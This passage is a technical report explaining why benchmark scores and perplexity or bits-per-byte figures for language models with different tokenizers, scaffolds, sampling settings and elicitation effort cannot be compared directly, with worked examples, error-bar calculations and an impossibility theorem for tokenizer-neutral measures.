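# Why capability comparisons between AI models with different tokenizers and test setups mislead

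## What does a capability score measure, and when are two scores comparable?

A capability score summarises how well an AI model does on a fixed set of tasks, such as 77% of the questions on a science test or 60% of a list of programming jobs. Developers publish scores when they release a model, outside groups compile them into leaderboards, and buyers, journalists and governments use them to judge which model is stronger. A score depends on both the model and how it was tested, though most readers attribute it to the model alone. The same model can get a different score if testers change the wording of the questions, the software, the time allowed or the way of marking.

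### From tokens to test scores

This report covers language models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and continue whatever text a user supplies. They process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a set vocabulary. One tokenizer might split "unbelievable" into three tokens while another keeps it whole.

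Tokenizers differ between model families, and sometimes between versions of one model, so "a thousand tokens" is not a fixed amount of text. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the new tokenizer would turn the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Simon Willison (2026) tested the standing instructions for Opus 4.7 and got 7,335 tokens with the new tokenizer and 5,039 with the Opus 4.6 tokenizer, a ratio of 1.46.

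The model predicts the next token by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For "The capital of France is", it might give 0.9 to "Paris" and tiny fractions to the rest. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At 0, the software takes the most likely token. At 1, it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same model can answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in another.

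A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers. GPQA Diamond, a widely used one, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the larger set it is drawn from, 448 questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. People who had or were working towards doctorates in the field scored 65% on the larger set, and skilled outsiders with web access scored 34%. The Diamond subset keeps the questions that both expert checkers got right and most outsiders got wrong.

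Evaluators run benchmark questions through a test harness, software that presents the tasks to a model, collects the answers and scores them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared how four public code libraries present GPQA Diamond. One ends the prompt by asking the model to think step by step, another requires the answer's last line to follow a set format, and the default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Two GPQA Diamond scores can therefore come from the same questions but different test procedures.

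Longer tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program, also need a scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated steps. Anthropic's coding product Claude Code is one example. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone shifted GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

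Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show its full ability in a test. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers techniques such as writing prompts that break a task into parts, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, and generating several answers and keeping the best. The institute cites research estimating that such techniques improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. With too little elicitation, known as under-elicitation, a model scores below its ability.

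A score that is too low does the most harm near a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers further safeguards or review under a law or a developer's own safety policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was then unreleased. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that by 2 September the company had concluded Astra had reached it. The wording of the threshold may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging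 Face breach* that a revision was under way. The threshold's definition contains no test score, so evaluators have to argue from test results to the definition, and their conclusion depends on the choices they made in testing.

### What goes into a score

Besides the model and the tasks, a score depends on the setup, meaning everything else that affects it. Each part can differ between two published numbers that bear the same benchmark's name:

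- The tasks themselves. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its models o3 and o4-mini, Epoch AI notes, because of trouble with the infrastructure.
- The prompt, including any solved examples. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares no examples with five, for base models, which have not yet had training to follow instructions and may not infer the task from a short prompt.
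- The sampling settings, such as temperature.
- The scaffold and its tools.
- The inference budget: the tokens, time, money or attempts that a model may spend on a task. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, and some of the companies that host the model impose a lower limit.
- The machine, including the service that runs the model. One hosting service, which Epoch AI reached through an intermediary, never received the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so all three levels performed alike.
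- The scoring rule. Some evaluators rescale scores so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 100. On a four-option test, 77% then becomes (77 − 25)/75, or about 69%, from the very same answers.

Suppose one group publishes a score for model A in setup 1 and another group publishes a score for model B in setup 2, on the same tasks. Write $S(A,1)$ for A's score in setup 1, and so on. Adding and subtracting $S(B,1)$ splits the published gap in two:

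$$S(A,1)-S(B,2)=\underbrace{[S(A,1)-S(B,1)]}_{\text{model difference}}+\underbrace{[S(B,1)-S(B,2)]}_{\text{setup effect}}$$

The setup effect is the change in model B's score when B moves from one setup to the other. Anyone who attributes the whole published gap to the models assumes that this effect is zero. An evaluator can remove the effect by running both models in one setup, or test whether it is close to zero by running B in both setups.

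Sometimes the test setup has a large effect on a model's score. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* took away o4-mini's tools on MatSciBench, a materials-science benchmark, and the score fell from 74% to 38%. In other cases the effect looks small. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied over a similar range. This is decent evidence that prompt wording matters little for that kind of model on that kind of test, though a true shift of two or three points would be hard to detect with 198 questions.

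Evaluators can't always match every part of the test setup across models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) set temperature to 1 for every model; several of OpenAI's reasoning models accept no other value. When Claude Sonnet 5 was released, Willison noted that it no longer accepts a temperature setting. When part of the setup can't be matched, the evaluator has to show that the mismatch makes little difference to the scores.

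Matching test conditions is not enough to make scores a useful comparison of models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which the scaffold made the decisions that mattered and the scorer checked only the form of the output. Seven models tested under the same conditions submitted byte-identical outputs, so their equal scores did not show which model was better. A setup has to leave enough of the work to the model for its ability to affect the score.

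### Two comparisons that can disagree

People who ask which of two models is better may want either of two things. They may want to know which does better under identical conditions (call this the matched comparison), or what each can do at its best (the best-effort comparison). Both are legitimate, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders without any mistake in the testing. The figures here are invented:

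| Setup | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold, the same for both | 62% | 57% |
| Scaffold tuned for A | 68% | 55% |
| Scaffold tuned for B | 59% | 74% |

In the plain scaffold, A leads by 5 points. Comparing each model's best score, B leads by 6 points, 74% to 68%. A company that must fit one of the models into an existing system similar to the plain scaffold should pick A. A government office that wants to know what a skilled and patient attacker could get out of each model should worry more about B. The bottom row is also a matched comparison, and there B leads by 15 points. Identical conditions can still favor one model, so a matched result holds for the conditions tested, and extending it to others requires further evidence.

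The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government AI institutes, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators always apply the same scoring criteria and graders to every model, because otherwise score differences could reflect the grading rather than the models. It advises evaluators to decide whether to hold prompts and inference settings constant based on what they want to learn, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a good one. Epoch AI takes a similar view of agents. It considers a standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models, but favors leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the strongest systems can do.

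The best-effort comparison is harder to do honestly. Nobody can try every setup, so the highest score found is normally a lower bound on the model's ability. If a team spends a month on one model and an afternoon on the other, the difference in scores partly reflects the difference in effort. Scores can also be too high. If evaluators adjust prompts on the same questions they later report, the score can rise only through luck and fit to those questions. NAAIMES counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation and recommends using separate questions for tuning and for the final result.

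Many tests mix the two designs. *InferenceBench* (2026), which tests how well agents can speed up the software that runs language models, gives every agent the same prompt template, hardware and time budget. But the Anthropic models run in Claude Code, the OpenAI models in OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 in a scaffold called OpenCode. A score gap between a Claude model and a GPT model is therefore a gap between two combinations of model and scaffold. The gap between Gemini and GLM-5 is closer to a difference between models, because those two share a scaffold.

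### Random error and systematic error

Even a perfectly matched comparison contains chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of similar questions. The score then estimates how the model would do on the whole pool, and another draw would have given a somewhat different score. For answers marked simply right or wrong, the typical size of this error, the standard error, depends on the share of right answers $p$ and the number of questions $n$. With 77% right on 198 questions:

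$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.77\times0.23}{198}}\approx0.030$$

The standard error is 3.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.9 points, on either side of the score. Intervals built this way would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. A score of 77% is therefore compatible with a true ability from roughly 71% to 83%.

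The gap between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score alone, because both scores are noisy. If each model scores near 77% and only the totals are public, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{3.0^2+3.0^2}$, or about 4.2 points, so the gap must exceed about 8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level. An analyst who has both models' answers to each question can often detect smaller gaps. Many gaps on leaderboards are smaller than 8 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

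How much of this uncertainty matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions. If a claim is only about these 198 questions, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, and the interval above is too wide. Two models can differ significantly on these questions but not on the wider pool. Most people who cite a GPQA Diamond score mean something about scientific reasoning in general, so they usually need the wider interval.

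Random error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Repeating the same questions helps less, because it averages out only the randomness in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

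Systematic error, by contrast, pushes the score the same way every time, so averaging doesn't remove it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) opens its discussion of testing with the example of a limit on response length that stops the model before it reaches its answer. Suppose a model would get 77% right with enough room, and the limit cuts off one in twenty of its right answers. The expected score is then 0.95 × 77%, or about 73%, however long the test is. With 198 questions, the interval around 73% is about 6 points either way and still includes 77%. With 19,800 questions, it shrinks to about 0.6 points either way and excludes 77%. The larger test gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and its error bar doesn't reflect the bias.

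A systematic error doesn't change the gap between two models' scores if it lowers both by the same amount, but it often lowers one more than the other. For example, the same token limit is more restrictive for a model that writes longer answers or whose tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens.

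## Why can't the losses of models with different tokenizers be compared directly?

Tokenizers also affect comparisons of loss, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, such as books or encyclopedia articles. Researchers often measure loss instead of giving a model tasks. It needs no answer key and changes smoothly as a model improves. Outsiders can measure it mainly for models whose files are public. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate it.

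### Per-token loss and perplexity

To compute the loss, software feeds a text to the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_N$, the per-token loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

$$\ell=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A lower loss is better. The loss is in nats if computed with natural logarithms and in bits if computed with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the per-token loss, $e^{\ell}$. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

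Per-token losses can't be compared directly because the number of tokens, $N$, depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models both give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1 in 1,000 at some point in a text. One tokenizer keeps the word whole, so the loss is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, over one token. The other splits it into three tokens, to which its model gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. These multiply to 1 in 1,000, so the total loss is again 6.9 nats, but the average per token is 2.3. On this word, the first model has a perplexity of 1,000 and the second a perplexity of 10, although both gave it the same probability.

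Over a longer text, the same effect can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented models on a text of 1,000 bytes (a byte is the basic unit of computer storage, and a plain English letter takes up one):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Per-token loss | 2.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Total loss | 500 nats (721 bits) | 480 nats (692 bits) |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

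A has a much lower perplexity, but B has the lower total loss, so the probability B gave the whole text is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times as high as A's. A's perplexity is lower only because its tokenizer spreads the loss over 50 more tokens, many of them presumably easy to predict, like the end of a word whose beginning the model has already seen.

Reversals like this happen with real models. Taylor and McCoy measured 18 released models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The Mixtral models' tokenizer produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's, and Gemma's produced 2.1% more. To make the models comparable, they divided each model's total loss by the number of tokens that Llama 3's tokenizer produces. If a model has perplexity $P$ on $n$ tokens and the reference count is $m$, its adjusted perplexity is $P^{\,n/m}$. Mixtral 8x7B beat Gemma 3 27B on raw perplexity, 4.10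 to 4.74, but trailed after the adjustment, 4.99 to 4.90. The adjusted gap is only about 1% of the total loss and comes from a single data set, so it's weak evidence that Gemma predicts text better, but the reversal is good evidence that Mixtral's large raw lead came from its tokenizer.

### Bits per byte and word-level perplexity

The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. Bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes, $B$. Multiplying and dividing by the token count splits it into two factors:

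$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{total loss in bits}}{B}=\underbrace{\frac{N}{B}}_{\text{tokens per byte}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\text{total loss in bits}}{N}}_{\text{bits per token}}$$

Model A scores 0.25 tokens per byte × 2.89 bits per token, or 0.72 bits per byte. Model B scores 0.20 × 3.46, or 0.69. A compression program can use a model's probabilities to store a text in about as many bits as the model's total loss, so the score is roughly how many bits each byte of text would take to store. Uncompressed, the 1,000-byte text takes 8,000 bits. With model B, it would take about 692, not counting the space for the model itself.

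Word-level perplexity applies the same remedy with words as the unit: divide the total loss by the number of words, then take the exponential. Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, reported it for PG19, a collection of books published before 1919. The test portion has 6,966,499 words, which their tokenizer split into 10,229,476 tokens, or 1.47 tokens per word. Their largest model had a loss of 3.22 bits per token, so its word-level perplexity was

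$$2^{\,3.22\times 10{,}229{,}476/6{,}966{,}499}\approx 26.5$$

Its perplexity per token was only $2^{3.22}$, or 9.3. A reader who compared this with another model's word-level perplexity would badly overrate it. Hutchins and colleagues also saw the reversal shown in the table. When they replaced a general-purpose vocabulary with one built from PG19, the loss per token rose, but there were fewer tokens and word-level perplexity improved slightly.

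On one fixed text, word-level perplexity and bits per byte always rank models in the same order, since both depend only on the total loss. They differ in how large a gap between models looks. Perplexity grows exponentially with loss, so at a word-level perplexity of 26.5, a 1% difference in loss becomes a difference of more than 3% in perplexity.

Converting losses to bits per byte doesn't reduce other effects of the test setup, such as the bias from splitting up long texts. A text is often longer than a model can read at once, so evaluators cut it into windows and score each one separately. The model then has to predict the first tokens of every window with almost no context. A model with longer windows has fewer such tokens to predict, and Biderman and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Press and colleagues that the practice systematically favors such models.

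### The probability of other tokenizations

The total loss is slightly too high, because the standard calculation scores only one way of splitting the text. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova et al., 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary with the tokens a, b, c, ab, ca and cab, which allows four tokenizations of the string "cab": cab, ca/b, c/ab and c/a/b. A tokenizer always outputs the same one, called the canonical tokenization, but the model assigns some probability to all four. The model's full probability for the string is the sum over all of them, called the marginal probability.

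Scoring only the canonical tokenization therefore misses some probability. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that the scores of all possible texts can then add up to less than 1. Let $Z$ be the probability that a model, generating freely, produces a canonical tokenization. If software forbids non-canonical tokenizations and rescales the probabilities of the canonical ones, the expected loss falls by exactly $-\log Z$ per text, provided that real data is always canonically tokenized. This reduction is 0.15 bits when $Z=0.9$. $Z$ may be much lower for long documents, since each additional token is another chance to depart from the canonical tokenization.

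In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) argue for reporting the marginal probability, because the canonical score partly measures how well the tokenizer handles unfamiliar text. Adding up every tokenization of a long text is infeasible, since their number grows exponentially with its length. Cao and Rimell therefore used importance sampling: they drew 128 random tokenizations of each document and weighted each one's probability according to how likely it was to be drawn. For their models, which were trained on news articles, using the marginal probability hardly changed word-level perplexity on English news from the same source. It lowered perplexity by up to 1.9% on abstracts of scientific papers and by 0.9% on German web text.

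Chirkova and colleagues extended the method to any tokenizer and tried it on two older models, GPT-2 and BLOOM. The gap in bits per character was below 0.5% in most cases, but reached 1.3% for Basque, 1.6% for Twitter posts and 2.0% for transcribed speeches. Long, rare words such as "temnospondyls" contributed most to it. Cao and Rimell's percentages are for perplexity, and a 1.9% fall in a perplexity of 179 is a fall of only about 0.4% in the loss. On a common scale, the gap is usually well under 1% in both studies.

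The evidence on later models is mixed. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) finds that the canonical tokenization is in practice the most likely one, and that its probability is very close to the text's total probability over all tokenizations. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) reports that summing over tokenizations significantly lowered bits per byte for all four models it tried, including Llama 3.1 8B and phi-4, and that the most likely tokenization of its test text was often not the canonical one. That result comes from the first 4,000 bytes of one data set, so it doesn't overturn the earlier estimates. Such a gap can decide a ranking only when two models are already very close, as Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 3 27B were.

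### Is bits per byte independent of the tokenizer?

Researchers often write that bits per byte doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, collect eight examples, including one that calls it a "tokenizer independent version of perplexity". They test the claim on models that have learned nothing, reasoning that these models should all get the same score if the tokenizer doesn't affect it.

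Their untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, each token then costs $\log_2 V$ bits, whatever the text. (Real models with random starting values come close to this under modern methods of setting those values. In one of their examples the difference is 0.0045 bits per token, against a total of 15.) Per-token loss fails the test at once, since it ranks the untrained model with the smallest vocabulary first. Bits per byte for an untrained model is

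$$\frac{N}{B}\times\log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token and lowers the number of tokens needed for a given text, because longer tokens cover more text. Two models have the same total loss on that text only if these changes cancel exactly.

Schaeffer and Koyejo checked this on English web pages with byte-pair encoding, the most common way of building a tokenizer. It starts with the 256 possible bytes as its vocabulary, finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats. They built the vocabulary from 10 gigabytes of text and counted tokens on another gigabyte, at every vocabulary size from 256 to about a million. Three of those sizes show the pattern (the tokens per byte in the lower two rows follow from the other columns):

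| Vocabulary size | Bits per token | Tokens per byte | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8.00 | 1.000 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 14.56 | 0.222 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.00 | 0.197 | 3.93 |

The lowest value is at a vocabulary of 24,114 tokens. Increasing the vocabulary from there to a million raises each token's contribution by 37% but reduces the number of tokens in the text by only 12%. The minimum isn't a recommended vocabulary size, and it varies widely, from 504 tokens for Hindi to 8,271 for computer code and 117,360 for Russian. For Chinese, no minimum appeared in the range tested.

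How the vocabulary is built matters too. SuperBPE is a variant of byte-pair encoding that also merges across word boundaries, so a common phrase can become one token. Its developers released a SuperBPE tokenizer and an ordinary one, both with 200,000 tokens. On the English test text, an untrained model's loss is 0.88 bits per byte lower with the SuperBPE tokenizer than with the ordinary one.

The head start comes from the data used to build the tokenizer. An untrained model with the 24,114-token vocabulary gives " the", with its leading space, a probability of 1 in 24,114, assuming such a common string is a single token. An untrained model that reads single bytes needs four of them for the same string, so it gives a probability of 1 in $256^4$, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. The first model does better because its tokenizer already contains information about which strings are common in English.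 Schaeffer and Koyejo confirm this with a tokenizer that learns nothing from data and cuts text into blocks of $k$ bytes. Its vocabulary has $256^k$ entries, so an untrained model's loss is $8k$ bits per token. There are $1/k$ tokens per byte, so the loss is exactly 8 bits per byte for every $k$.

It would be a mistake to subtract 0.88 from the gap between two trained models. Training teaches a model which strings are common, and a model whose tokenizer gave it less help has more to gain. Schaeffer and Koyejo also report on a set of trained models, of roughly a billion parameters each, which read the same documents through dozens of different tokenizers. All but one outlier scored 0.75 bits per byte or less on text held back from training, so no two of them could differ by 0.88. The test proves that a tokenizer contributes to the score. How much of a trained model's score it contributes is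 a separate question, which untrained models can't answer. (Whether a lower loss goes with better scores on tasks is a separate question as well.)

The common claim is right in the narrower sense that two models that give every text the same probability get the same bits per byte, however their tokenizers split the text. Their per-token losses can still differ. Bits per byte measures the tokenizer and the model together. This is fine for judging which of two finished systems predicts a text better, since nobody uses the model without its tokenizer, but it becomes a problem when a researcher attributes the difference to what the model learned in training.

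### Unigram-normalized loss

Another proposal corrects for the tokenizer by comparing each model with a simple baseline. Roh, Oh and Lee (2020), in *Unigram-Normalized Perplexity as a Language Model Performance Measure with Different Vocabulary Sizes*, use a unigram model, which ignores context and predicts every token with its overall frequency. Tao and colleagues turned the idea into a loss in 2024, in a study of how large a vocabulary should be. If $u(t_i)$ is the frequency of token $t_i$, the unigram-normalized loss is

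$$\ell_u=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})}{u(t_i)}$$

Roh and colleagues subtract a unigram model's per-token loss from the per-token loss of the model being tested. A model that has learned only token frequencies scores 0, and a better model scores below 0. The researchers describe this measure as robust to vocabulary size.

The token count is still in the denominator, though. Schaeffer and Koyejo rewrite the loss, measured in bits, as

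$$\ell_u=\frac{B}{N}\times\big[\text{bits per byte of the model}-\text{bits per byte of the unigram model}\big]$$

Changing the tokenizer changes both the number of bytes per token, $B/N$, and the unigram baseline. Suppose two models both have a total loss of 500 nats on a text. The first model's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens, with a unigram loss of 7.0 nats per token. The second's splits it into 200 tokens, with a unigram loss of 7.6 nats per token. The normalized losses are then (500 − 1,750)/250 = −5.0 and (500 − 1,520)/200 = −5.1, so the second model scores better even though both gave the text the same probability.

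Tao and colleagues had defended the measure by showing that, across their training runs, it had a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. (On a single text, bits per character is proportional to bits per byte.) But those runs covered models from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, not counting the parameters tied to the vocabulary. Larger models do better on any reasonable measure of loss, so pooling the sizes produces a high correlation almost automatically. The correlation doesn't show whether the two measures agree about vocabularies, which is what it was meant to show.

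Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 data points off the published chart and grouped them by model size. Within individual sizes, the correlations ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. When they subtracted each size's average from both measures to remove the effect of size, the overall correlation fell to 0.057. Reading values off a chart is imprecise, but shifting every point by up to a pixel always kept this figure between 0.046 and 0.067.

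The two supposedly neutral measures also lead to different choices of vocabulary size. Bits per character was lowest at the largest vocabulary in the study, 96,256 tokens, for every model size. The unigram-normalized loss was lowest somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens. A researcher couldn't tell from this data which choice is right.

### Why no measure can be fully neutral

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. They list three properties that one would want from a score:

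- **The truth wins.** With a given tokenizer, a model that predicts texts with their true probabilities gets a better expected score than any model that predicts something else.
- **Same predictions, same score.** If two models give every text the same probability, they score the same, however their tokenizers split the text.
- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing score the same under every tokenizer.

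The theorem says that no score has all three if there are two tokenizers whose untrained models make different predictions. (The tokenizers must also be lossless, meaning that one can recover the exact text from the tokens.)

To prove this, call the tokenizers 1 and 2, and suppose texts occur with the probabilities that untrained model 1 predicts. Now build another model on tokenizer 1, called the copy, that gives every text the same probability as untrained model 2 does. Because the true probabilities score strictly better than any others, untrained model 1 scores strictly better than the copy. Because the same predictions get the same score, the copy scores exactly as well as untrained model 2. So untrained model 1 scores strictly better than untrained model 2, and they don't tie.

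The proof assumes that the copy exists. It does if models can be arbitrary functions, but a network of fixed size might be unable to imitate exactly the predictions of a model with another tokenizer. A score that works only for a restricted class of models could in principle exist despite the theorem, though Schaeffer and Koyejo don't offer one and it isn't obvious what it would look like.

Anyone who picks a score thus gives up at least one of the properties, and with it the ability to answer some question:

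| Score | What it gives up | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token loss, perplexity | Same predictions, same score; untrained models tie | Which of two models with the same tokenizer predicts this text better? |
| Bits per byte, word-level perplexity | Untrained models tie | Which tokenizer and model together encode this text in fewer bits? |
| Bits per byte minus the untrained model's bits per byte | Same predictions, same score | How far has each model moved from its tokenizer's starting point? |
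| Unigram-normalized loss | Same predictions, same score | How much better is each model, per token, than token frequencies alone? |

Untrained models all have a unigram-normalized loss of 0, but only if "untrained" describes a model that assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency.

The questions can have different answers for the same two models. If model A from the first table has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and model B has one of 200,000, then before training A would have scored 0.25 × 14.97, or 3.74 bits per byte, and B 0.20 × 17.61, or 3.52. Training lowered A's score by 3.02 bits per byte and B's by only 2.83. B still encodes the text in fewer bits, so it is the better choice for someone who wants to predict such text. A researcher studying how much each network learned has some reason to prefer A, although part of what A learned was already built into B's tokenizer.

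### Comparisons across languages

All of this assumes that the models read the same text. When researchers compare how well a model handles German and English, the texts differ too. Bytes are a poor unit for comparing languages, because computers usually store a Russian letter as two bytes and a Hindi letter as three. This probably partly explains why the lowest score of an untrained model in the tests by Schaeffer and Koyejo was 1.83 bits per byte for Russian and 3.24 for English.

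Researchers therefore use translations of the same sentences, and sometimes divide the loss in every language by the length of the English version. This corrects for length but not for wording. A model's loss depends on how predictable the words are, and a translator can express the same meaning in predictable or surprising words. In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) tested the effect of wording using about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four human translations into German. They trained small models on European Parliament proceedings and compared each English sentence's score with the scores of its four translations. For about half of the sentences, the English score fell between the translations' scores, so the choice of translation decided which language looked easier.

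Averages were steadier, with each of the four complete German sets scoring between 2.09 and 2.20 bits per character, below the English figure of 2.27. German scored above English only when Poelman and de Lhoneux put the hardest translation of every sentence into one set, which gave 2.44. A set of the easiest translations gave 1.82. No ordinary test set would be that extreme, but the range is wide compared with the gap between the languages, and a test set with a single translation of each sentence doesn't show where in that range it lies.

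## How do tokenizers affect task scores and token budgets?

People care about a model's loss mostly because they expect a model that predicts text better to do better on tasks. This seems roughly right for models that share a training recipe and a tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite a 2024 study by Du and colleagues in which such models reached the same task scores when they had the same loss. The link between loss and task scores is much weaker when the tokenizers differ.

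### Loss and task scores

Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, trained and released a large set of small models to study tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo took their trained models, which all read the same documents, from this set. These models have the same 24 layers and, between them, 85 different tokenizers. (They still ranged from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters, because a larger vocabulary needs more of them.) The two researchers measured each model's bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks, including the reference answers, and compared it with the model's score on the same benchmark:

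| Benchmark | Task | Correlation of bits per byte with score | Strongest correlation that noise allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | Write short Python programs | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | Write Python functions | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | Solve school math problems | −0.30 | 0.66 |

Lower bits per byte is better, so a reliable link with task scores would produce a correlation near −1. The strongest correlation here, on GSM8K, accounts for only 9% of the variance in scores.

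The last column accounts for noise, since training the same model twice gives two different scores. If scores vary $k$ times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs, noise limits any correlation to $\sqrt{1-1/k^2}$. For MBPP, $k$ was only 1.2, which gives a limit of 0.55, and noise in the loss lowers it to 0.51. All four correlations are less than half their limits, so noise only partly explains why they are weak.

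Tomasz Limisiewicz, who also studies tokenization, objected that developers should measure loss on held-out training text instead of on the benchmark. On that text, lower bits per byte correlated with higher GSM8K scores (rank correlation −0.65). Schaeffer and Koyejo reply that the result depends on the choice of text, since with multilingual text, models with worse loss tended to score higher on BLiMP (+0.31) and MBPP (+0.36). Loss on one text can therefore be a useful early signal for one benchmark and misleading for another. A developer who only wants to discard bad tokenizers early could still reasonably use loss on held-out training text, after checking that the correlation holds for the benchmark they care about.

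### Format, decision and rendering

Loss and scores can come apart because the loss includes costs that don't affect the score. Take a multiple-choice question with prompt $x$ and correct answer text $y$. Let $F$ be the event that the model's response is one of the offered options, and $c$ the event that it is the correct one. The number of bits the model needs for the correct answer, its code length, splits exactly into three terms:

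$$-\log_2 p(y\mid x)=\underbrace{-\log_2 p(F\mid x)}_{\text{format}}+\underbrace{-\log_2 p(c\mid F,x)}_{\text{decision}}+\underbrace{-\log_2 p(y\mid c,F,x)}_{\text{rendering}}$$

The format term is the model's loss on responding with any of the options. The decision term is its loss on choosing the correct option from among them, and the rendering term is its loss on the exact wording.

Suppose a question has the options Paris, London, Berlin and Rome, and Paris is correct. Each option has only one wording, so the rendering term is zero. Model A gives the four options a total probability of 1/64 and gives half of that to Paris, so its format term is 6 bits and its decision term is 1 bit. Model B gives the four options a total of 1/8, with 40% of that on Paris and 45% on London, so its format term is 3 bits and its decision term is about 1.3 bits. The total code length is 7 bits for A and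 about 4.3 bits for B. B has the lower loss but chooses London, while A chooses Paris.

Test software that picks the most likely option compares the options only with each other, so multiple-choice accuracy depends only on the decision term, and only on which option ranks first. The rendering term matters more when models write out their answers. Many different solutions to a GSM8K problem end in the same number, so a model that spreads its probability over them will have a high loss on the one reference solution without solving fewer problems.

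Schaeffer and Koyejo computed the split for 49 released models to see which term varies between tokenizers. They used two sets of models and four multiple-choice benchmarks, each once with option letters and once with the full answer texts. In all sixteen combinations, the decision term accounted for less than half of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers. For answer texts, its share ranged from 3% to 46%. The results for letters are less informative because all of these models guessed at random when they had to answer with a letter, which left little room for their decision terms to differ. The decision term's share might be larger for stronger models.

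### What tokenizers do to ability

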